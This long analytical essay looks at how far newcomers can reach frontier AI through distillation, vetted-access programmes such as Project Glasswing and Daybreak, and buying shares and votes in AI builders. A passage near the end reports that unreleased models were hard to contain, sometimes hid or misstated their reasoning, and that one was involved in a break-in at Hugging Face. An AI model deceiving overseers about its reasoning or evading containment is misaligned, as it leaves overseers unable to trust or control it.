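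The experiments behind such a model cost much more. In 2025, MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year on research compute, and Z.ai about $370 million. A newcomer that downloads the model avoids spending that much, but the saving is only 1 or 2 per cent of the $20 billion a year it would need to compete with the leaders. The newest open models are larger and presumably cost more to develop, so downloading one saves more.

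The newcomer still has to pay for later training, including the expert work and practice environments, and for running the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Renting those chips to run a single copy would cost about $500,000 a year. Further training would need several times as much memory.

A company can make a lot of progress by reusing a base model. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

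However, a newcomer that builds on other companies' base models needs those companies to keep publishing them. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved in that direction. Every other newcomer can also download the same files. Starting from an open-weight base is a cheap way to get a good model, but most of the cost of reaching the frontier remains.

### What builders do about copying

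The leaders can limit who uses their models, watch for mass copying and hold back their best work. All three have become more common since February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. TechInformed reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. To detect the copying, a builder has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

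The campaigns were also cheap. Epoch cites an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, or 160 billion in total, which is 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At $25 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for the output of its Opus models, the campaigns would have cost about $4 million.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that improper use is now much larger. Fried reports that customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms of service accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some outside experts infer that much of this was distillation, but Anthropic's terms also forbid other things, such as use from China, where many people just want a good model for their own work.

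The figure is large enough to call for caution. If the share was the same in the third quarter, improper use brought in between $850 million and $1.2 billion that quarter, at least 200 times the estimated price of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Either distillation has grown enormously, or most of this revenue came from something other than distillation.

The accusations also serve Anthropic's interests. In July the company cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls on its Chinese competitors (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). But the US National Security Agency made similar accusations in a September advisory, saying that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory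 nor Anthropic's own disclosures measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

In October Anthropic made copying harder by stopping customers from editing the record of a conversation, which some had apparently done to draw out the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Restricting access to the newest models may also help. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse, including distillation, that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

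These measures seem to be slowing some competitors. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

A copier that one builder shuts out can go to another. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The law gives builders little help because distillation is not illegal (Reuters, 2026, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated.

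Limits on chips may slow a newcomer more than limits on copying would. Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries by requiring licences. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to these chips abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters, and by Raschka's method a model falls another day behind every day until its maker replaces it. Just before the next release, the lag would reach about eight months if releases were six months apart, or about 14 months if they were a year apart. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the measurements in the table.

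Someone who stole a frontier model's parameters would avoid nearly all of its training cost but would still have to pay to run it and to develop the next one.

### Models that outsiders never see

A laboratory can distil only models it can use. If the leaders keep their newest models for their own research, copiers have to learn from older ones while the leaders use the newer ones to develop the next generation.

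Suppose a leader's internal model is four months ahead of the one it sells, and a newcomer is three months behind the one on sale. The newcomer is then seven months behind the model the leader's researchers use. If that model doubles the speed of their research, those seven months will contain as much progress as 14 months did before. When Mowshowitz judged that Kimi K3 had reduced the lag, he added that "the months are denser now".

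There are good replies to this argument. Newcomers also use AI for research, and a model that is a few months old still speeds up their work. The leaders can't keep their best models private for long without giving up revenue they need. Anthropic, for example, owes its compute suppliers about $70 billion over the next year. Each model a leader releases gives copiers a better one to learn from. So far, the lag between released models has not clearly grown, even though the leaders have used AI in their research throughout 2026.

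That last reply is weaker than it looks, because every measurement of the lag leaves out the models that leaders keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. The evidence supports the claim that a well-run newcomer can stay within three to eight months of the best model on sale, partly by copying, but it can't show how far that newcomer is behind the best model in existence. If leaders held back their strongest models for longer, newcomers would appear to catch up on public tests even while the real gap grew.

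## Can an organisation be let in as a user without building anything?

An organisation that only wants to use the best models can ask a builder for access. Anyone can pay for the public models. For restricted ones, Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants through trusted access programmes and admit those who qualify. Heavy use costs millions of dollars a year, while a builder spends billions, so the main barrier is qualifying. The conditions for qualifying changed several times in 2026.

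### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to a chosen group instead of selling it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are four large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

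Members paid little at first because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if divided equally. After that, the price would be $25 per million input tokens (the text a user sends to the model) and $125 per million output tokens (the text it writes).

Anthropic had no formal application process for Mythos at the time. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet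 security requirements before using the model.

### The government restricts two models

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary scheme with the developers. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and the developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

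A week later, Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked risky requests about security and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

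The order followed a report from Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the risk was small because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so other people could check the claim.

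Lutnick relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June he let about 100 US agencies and companies return to Mythos 5, Capacity reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

### OpenAI's 13-day preview

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Lutnick readmitted the first Mythos users. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model first to a small group of customers. Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, puts the number at roughly 20 and says OpenAI didn't publish their names. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received its comments.

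OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release. But it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The administration approved a general release and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). The first customers therefore had a 13-day head start.

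The White House went through the voluntary scheme with leading AI companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

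### Who can get in now

Anthropic replaced its informal selection with published rules on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides security users into three tiers, all with access to the current restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers and requires further approval for its most specialised model. Higher tiers let users do riskier work without triggering the safeguards.

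| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What an applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Proof of identity, a description of their security work and secure logins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission (up to 75 users) | Evidence of a serious security programme or past testing work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
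| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids (up to 25 users) | Authority to test those systems, a need for work that the tier below blocks, and a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults applying for themselves | Identity checks and a defensive purpose |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Approval for advanced security testing |
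| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Members of Daybreak Red | Separate approval and a verified security setup |

The first condition is the applicant's line of work. Both programmes are for people who defend computer systems, and Anthropic runs a similar one for life scientists. A retailer can apply on behalf of its security team but not its marketing department.

The marketing department wouldn't gain much from access anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the restricted model is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and their results differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, for example, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6. In April, Glasswing members had a better model than anyone could buy, but today they mostly get the public model with fewer refusals.

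Nationality is a less explicit criterion than it was in June. Anthropic's rules don't list excluded countries, but an earlier October version gives grounds for refusing applicants. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. A security firm in a country with a hostile government could therefore be refused even with excellent credentials.

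For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can qualify with one recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credit or a recognised accreditation needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to decide in two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has slowed the middle tier. It sets no target for the top tier.

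The security requirements probably exclude more small firms than the fees do. For the two higher tiers, an organisation must run background checks, control its employees' devices and limit where its computers can send data. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse, which may be unacceptable to a company with confidential client files.

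An existing relationship helps too. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its top tier without making them qualify again for current models. OpenAI still provides an older security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but only to customers who already had access.

At least five of the 11 outside launch partners also supplied Anthropic with chips or computing: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia. This doesn't prove favouritism, because much of the world depends on their software and equipment. But a newcomer cannot gain that kind of position just by applying for access.

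Nor can it simply offer to pay more. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

### What a year of heavy use costs

Suppose an organisation with 500 engineers has a restricted model write 100 billion tokens in a year. That is 800,000 tokens per engineer per working day, far more than they could read, so most of it would come from AI agents working through code on their own. The output would cost $12.5 million at the first Glasswing price of $125 per million tokens, or $4 million at Mythos 5.2's listed price of $40.

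The full bill is higher because it also includes the text the agents have to read. The last column of the table assumes ten input tokens for every output token, or a trillion input tokens a year.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Output only | Output and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 | $125 | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $4 million | $12 million |
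| Mythos 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $8 million | $24 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June preview | $5 | $30 | $3 million | $8 million |

The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, and an agent that rereads large programs could go well above it. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the cost. OpenAI, for example, takes 90 per cent off the input price for text its system has recently processed and stored.

The user must also pay for security. Five specialists at $250,000 each would add $1.25 million a year, bringing the total to about $13 million at Mythos 5.2's standard price. That is less than a thousandth of the $20 billion a year a frontier builder needs for research compute.

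A smaller user needs little money to start. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access and buy credits as needed. At the listed price, a million output tokens cost $40.

Mythos 5.2 is a better model than Mythos Preview, and its restricted output costs 68 per cent less. Few organisations that could pass the vetting for the higher tiers would struggle to pay for moderate use.

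### Does the head start help defenders?

Builders restrict these models mainly to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In Glasswing's first two months, its members found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

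The OpenBSD developers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it publicly. Everyone who runs OpenBSD can install the patch, so people who never had access to Mythos benefit too. This wider benefit is the best argument for admitting the makers of widely used software first.

However, finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and by June Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. An organisation that takes a year to install updates gains little from a few months' warning. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200.

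The head start was also short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, and was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave its model strong safeguards, but a less careful developer might not. Early access is still worth having for makers of software that millions of people use, provided they can repair flaws quickly.

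### Who chooses the winners?

Early access can also give established companies a commercial lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while many of their competitors waited. In June, Axios said it was too early to know whether companies with access would build products that others could not match.

Anthropic has since reduced this advantage. In August it let business customers check their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for direct access. The launch partners kept exclusive access for months rather than years, though they may have won customers or gained experience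 that lasts longer.

A more serious objection is that companies and officials decide who gets in without being accountable to those they turn away. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that applicants had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

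*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that EU law sets out when officials may demand access to a model, while the American threshold is classified. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to admit some users before others, and objects mainly to the lack of common standards and of any remedy for those left out.

The government has some reason to keep its test of hacking ability secret, since developers might otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold, but that doesn't justify keeping its rules for choosing trusted partners secret too. Anthropic's October rules show that a builder can publish its conditions and still restrict a dangerous model. They resolve only part of the objection, because they don't cover how the US government judges applicants for the top tier, and they let applicants reapply but provide no independent appeal.

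*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller AI developers worry customers might prefer models that appear to have government approval. The August scheme leaves out open-weight models, which spares their makers the review but could make those models look less trustworthy. A newcomer that plans to release its model's parameters could therefore lose customers without breaking any rule.

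Konwinski proposes another route, a research commons funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. He argues that safety improves when more people can find and correct mistakes. But he concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, and he wants it to have access to state-of-the-art models. Unless it could build those models itself, its researchers would still depend on private laboratories for access.

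### What an admitted user lacks

An admitted user has no secure right to the model. In June, customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and even the first Mythos 5 users to regain access waited two weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that companies that had started to rely on the models were frustrated. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick's letter readmitting the first users reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

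Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A careful customer would keep a second supplier or an open-weight model ready.

Building a model doesn't fully protect an organisation from the government either. The June order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Under the August scheme, a developer's staff would have only limited access to a model during the government's review. But a builder still has the model's parameters when a restriction ends, and it can negotiate with officials directly, as Anthropic did every day for two weeks while its customers could only wait.

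A user also cannot set the rules or count on keeping the same terms when a new model comes out. OpenAI lets Daybreak Blue members use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but the same freedom with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires the higher tier, which is closed to individual applicants.

The restrictions also limit what a customer can sell. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members pass their access on to customers. Anthropic allows security services and some products after a separate review, but not yet products that let customers give the restricted model their own instructions. A start-up therefore can't join a programme and resell access to companies that failed the vetting.

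An admitted user may never get access to the best model. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests showed it had critical hacking abilities. It gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of the weaker GPT-5.6 instead, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, but some staff at the leading companies now doubt that future models should be released at all.

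*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard to contain, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

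These sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share their view, but public evidence supports at least part of their account. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. No customer could use that version when he announced the proof.

A model can be dangerous even while it is kept inside the company. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic made the same point to Mills, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

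Mills reports that some people would keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and office work. A customer might then buy a proof or a drug design without being able to query the model directly. Passing today's vetting would not give the customer access, because the builder would have no programme for admitting outside users to the model.

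## Can a share of control be bought?

Investors can buy a share of a builder's profits, but control is much harder to buy because founders or a foundation hold the deciding votes at all five leading builders.

### What one per cent costs

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, so 1 per cent of the company cost about $9.7 billion. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a public offering at $83 a share. The offering raised $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on the second (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

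Anthropic's total value at $83 a share depends on which shares are counted. Using the final prospectus, capefearadvisors gives a value of $1.10 trillion for the about 13.2 billion shares due to be outstanding after the sale. It gives $1.51 trillion for 18.1 billion shares, a count that includes those Anthropic may still have to issue, mostly to employees and Amazon.

A buyer could therefore pay $11 billion for 1 per cent of today's shares and own only about 0.7 per cent once Anthropic had issued the rest. Keeping a full 1 per cent would cost $15 billion. Private valuations usually include shares not yet issued, so $15 billion is the fairer comparison with May's $9.7 billion.

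| Builder | Valuation | Price of 1% | Who has the deciding votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion at the offer price, November 2026 | $11 billion or $15 billion | Its founders and a trust |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, late 2026 (target) | $12.5 billion | The OpenAI Foundation |
| SpaceX | $1.75 trillion at its listing, June 2026 | $17.5 billion | Elon Musk |
| Meta | About $1.7 trillion, end of 2025 | $17 billion | Mark Zuckerberg |
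| Alphabet (Google) | About $3.8 trillion, end of 2025 | $38 billion | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |

OpenAI's figure is the least certain. It is a private valuation target that the company had already reduced, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The SpaceX figure, from Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026), includes the rocket business.

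### The votes that come with Anthropic's shares

Anthropic has five classes of ordinary stock, which its prospectus describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
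| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

A newcomer would buy Class A shares. If it bought 1 per cent of all outstanding shares, it would have slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the Class A votes, because about a third of the company's shares are Class N. Class A as a whole has 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the newcomer would have about 0.8 per cent of the general vote. An investor who had bought the entire public offering for $93.5 billion would have about 6.5 per cent.

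Neither could win a vote that the founders opposed. Besides the Class F share, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together add roughly another 10 per cent of the general vote. The prospectus warns ordinary shareholders that their votes will rarely change a result.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes two exceptions in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Class A holders would then choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't appoint. An investor buying today would be paying for influence that might not arrive for decades, or at all.

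Private investors had slightly more say before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops explains that holders of voting preferred shares elected one director. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they now choose that director too.

The right to sue a company's directors over how they balance profit against other interests costs much less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to do this. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in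 the outcome.

### Who can overrule whom

The founders decide most shareholder votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees themselves, and an investment of any size does not entitle the investor to a position.

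The trust's power is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it expects the trustees to focus on extreme, long-range issues, for example by making sure managers have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

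The trust holds a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. In early October one was empty, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie.

The founders may also be able to override the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under rules Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is still secret. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

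It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, had seen no explicit rule that gives this decision to the board. Without such a rule, the decision probably stays with the managers unless the directors step in.

### Control at the other builders

OpenAI gives outside shareholders even less say over its board. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints and removes every director. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they often supervise themselves, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

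Formal powers can also fail when people try to use them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after pressure from employees and investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, which gave it more influence than a small block of votes would have.

Founders control the other three builders through shares with extra votes. At Meta and Alphabet, these carry ten votes each. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of the company in such shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is:

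10*f* ÷ (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

The result exceeds one half when *f* is above one-eleventh, or about 9.1 per cent. Zuckerberg therefore controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 per cent of its shares. Page and Brin have just over half of Alphabet's votes, and many Alphabet shares have no vote at all. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June.

Investors have not made founders pay much for this control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control, so these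 returns don't prove that founder control improves results. But an AI builder has little reason to sell votes when many investors want to fund it.

Money buys more influence at laboratories further from the frontier. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral and a place on its strategic committee.

### What large investors got instead of votes

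Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't vote on general matters. Seven companies, including Google, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, at the same price. If one of them sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares convert to Class A and gain a vote.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic after the listing | Latest purchase | Business with Anthropic |
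|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None in November | Over $100 billion of cloud contracts; sells Claude to its own customers |
| Google | 13.4% | $10 billion | Over $100 billion of cloud contracts; designs TPUs; sells Claude |
| Nvidia | 0.9% | $10 billion | Makes chips that Anthropic rents |
| Microsoft | 0.1% | $1 billion | At least $47.2 billion of cloud purchases by 2033; sells Claude |
| Broadcom | 0.1% | $1 billion | About $125.2 billion of equipment rent over five years |

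Microsoft's and Broadcom's contracts with Anthropic are worth far more to them than their shares in it. Broadcom will collect $125 in rent for every dollar it invested in November, although it has to pay for the equipment out of that rent. Such contracts don't prove that an investor bought a share of control, because Anthropic needed the chips anyway.

Amazon has done best from the shares themselves. It lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares. At $83 each, those shares are worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the amount lent. capefearadvisors explains that an ownership cap delays most of the conversion. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6 per cent of Anthropic.

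The cloud companies also became major sellers of Claude. According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which collect a fee on those sales. This probably gives them more influence than a few per cent of the votes would, because Anthropic would struggle to replace all three at once. They were also among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview, along with Nvidia and Broadcom.

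The suppliers' financing and lease contracts also give them some formal rights. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, the right to use its models and products until 2032, and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The right to use the models matters most here because shareholders don't normally get it. Microsoft could negotiate these terms because it had supplied money and computers since 2019, when OpenAI had few other places to get them. A newcomer with only cash would have much less to offer.

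### Bostrom's proposal for wider ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that buying shares could still be the most realistic way to let more of the world take part. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes a governance model in which one or several companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and people and governments everywhere can buy their shares. He uses AGI to mean, roughly, AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security.

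In his fullest version, a single American company leads. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, may own shares in it, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Charities that work for all of humanity hold a significant share. The US government regulates safety but promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Some of the company's data centres are in other countries, which makes it harder for any one government to seize everything.

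Bostrom expects shared ownership to reduce conflict as well as spread profits. A rival state that owns shares in the American company gains if the company succeeds, so the state has less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Politicians and wealthy people who own shares have a personal reason to defend everyone's property rights. The plan also relies on company law and stock markets, which already work, whereas a new international organisation might take years to set up.

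An obvious objection is that taking part would still depend on wealth. The richest 1 per cent own almost half the world's wealth, and someone with no savings can't buy a share. Bostrom answers that governments, charities and religious organisations could invest on behalf of poor people, and that the realistic alternatives are worse.

Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If the members of one group own everything in equal shares, the coefficient is one minus that group's share of the population. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a nationalised American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

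That advantage applies to profits, but it nearly disappears for votes if founders keep control. Suppose seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the rest are spread among the public as unequally as share ownership in general. The coefficient for votes is then 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.90), or 0.95. With Bostrom's higher estimate of 0.92 in place of 0.90, it is 0.96, the same as for the nationalised project.

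Bostrom's own example allows for this kind of control. It includes shares with 1,000 votes each, and some of those shares could go to founders. If all the other shares had one vote, a founder with just over a thousandth of the company could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

Small investors might have little say even without founders in control. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies, mostly on shares bought with other people's money. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also leave decisions to a few people. The comparison is weak, because citizens can vote a government out, while an investor who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only move their money elsewhere.

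The host government is a more serious problem. Bostrom wants it to keep the power to stop unsafe development but give up the power to take the company's value. These powers are hard to separate, since an order to withdraw a model can destroy much of a company's value without seizing anything. For example, the June 2026 ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models let foreign shareholders keep their claim on the profits but stopped them from using the models.

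Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports of advanced AI, and that rivals such as China may therefore keep building their own. He replies that an American government project would give them even more reason to do so. To make interference less likely, he suggests laws, treaties and repeated public promises. He also points to defence companies such as Lockheed Martin, which have remained privately owned despite close government control. But those companies employ many voters in important political districts, and he concedes that an AGI company probably wouldn't.

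SpaceX and Anthropic have both listed their shares since he wrote his proposal in June 2025, which brings it closer to reality. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If they bought the full 20 per cent, they received little more than 1 per cent of the general vote.

Bostrom's plan would therefore spread profits more than control. Founders would have to give up votes to spread control, and his main argument for wide ownership gives them little reason to. He thinks a company with many influential shareholders is safer from nationalisation, but those shareholders would have the same financial reason to defend the company even if their shares carried no votes.

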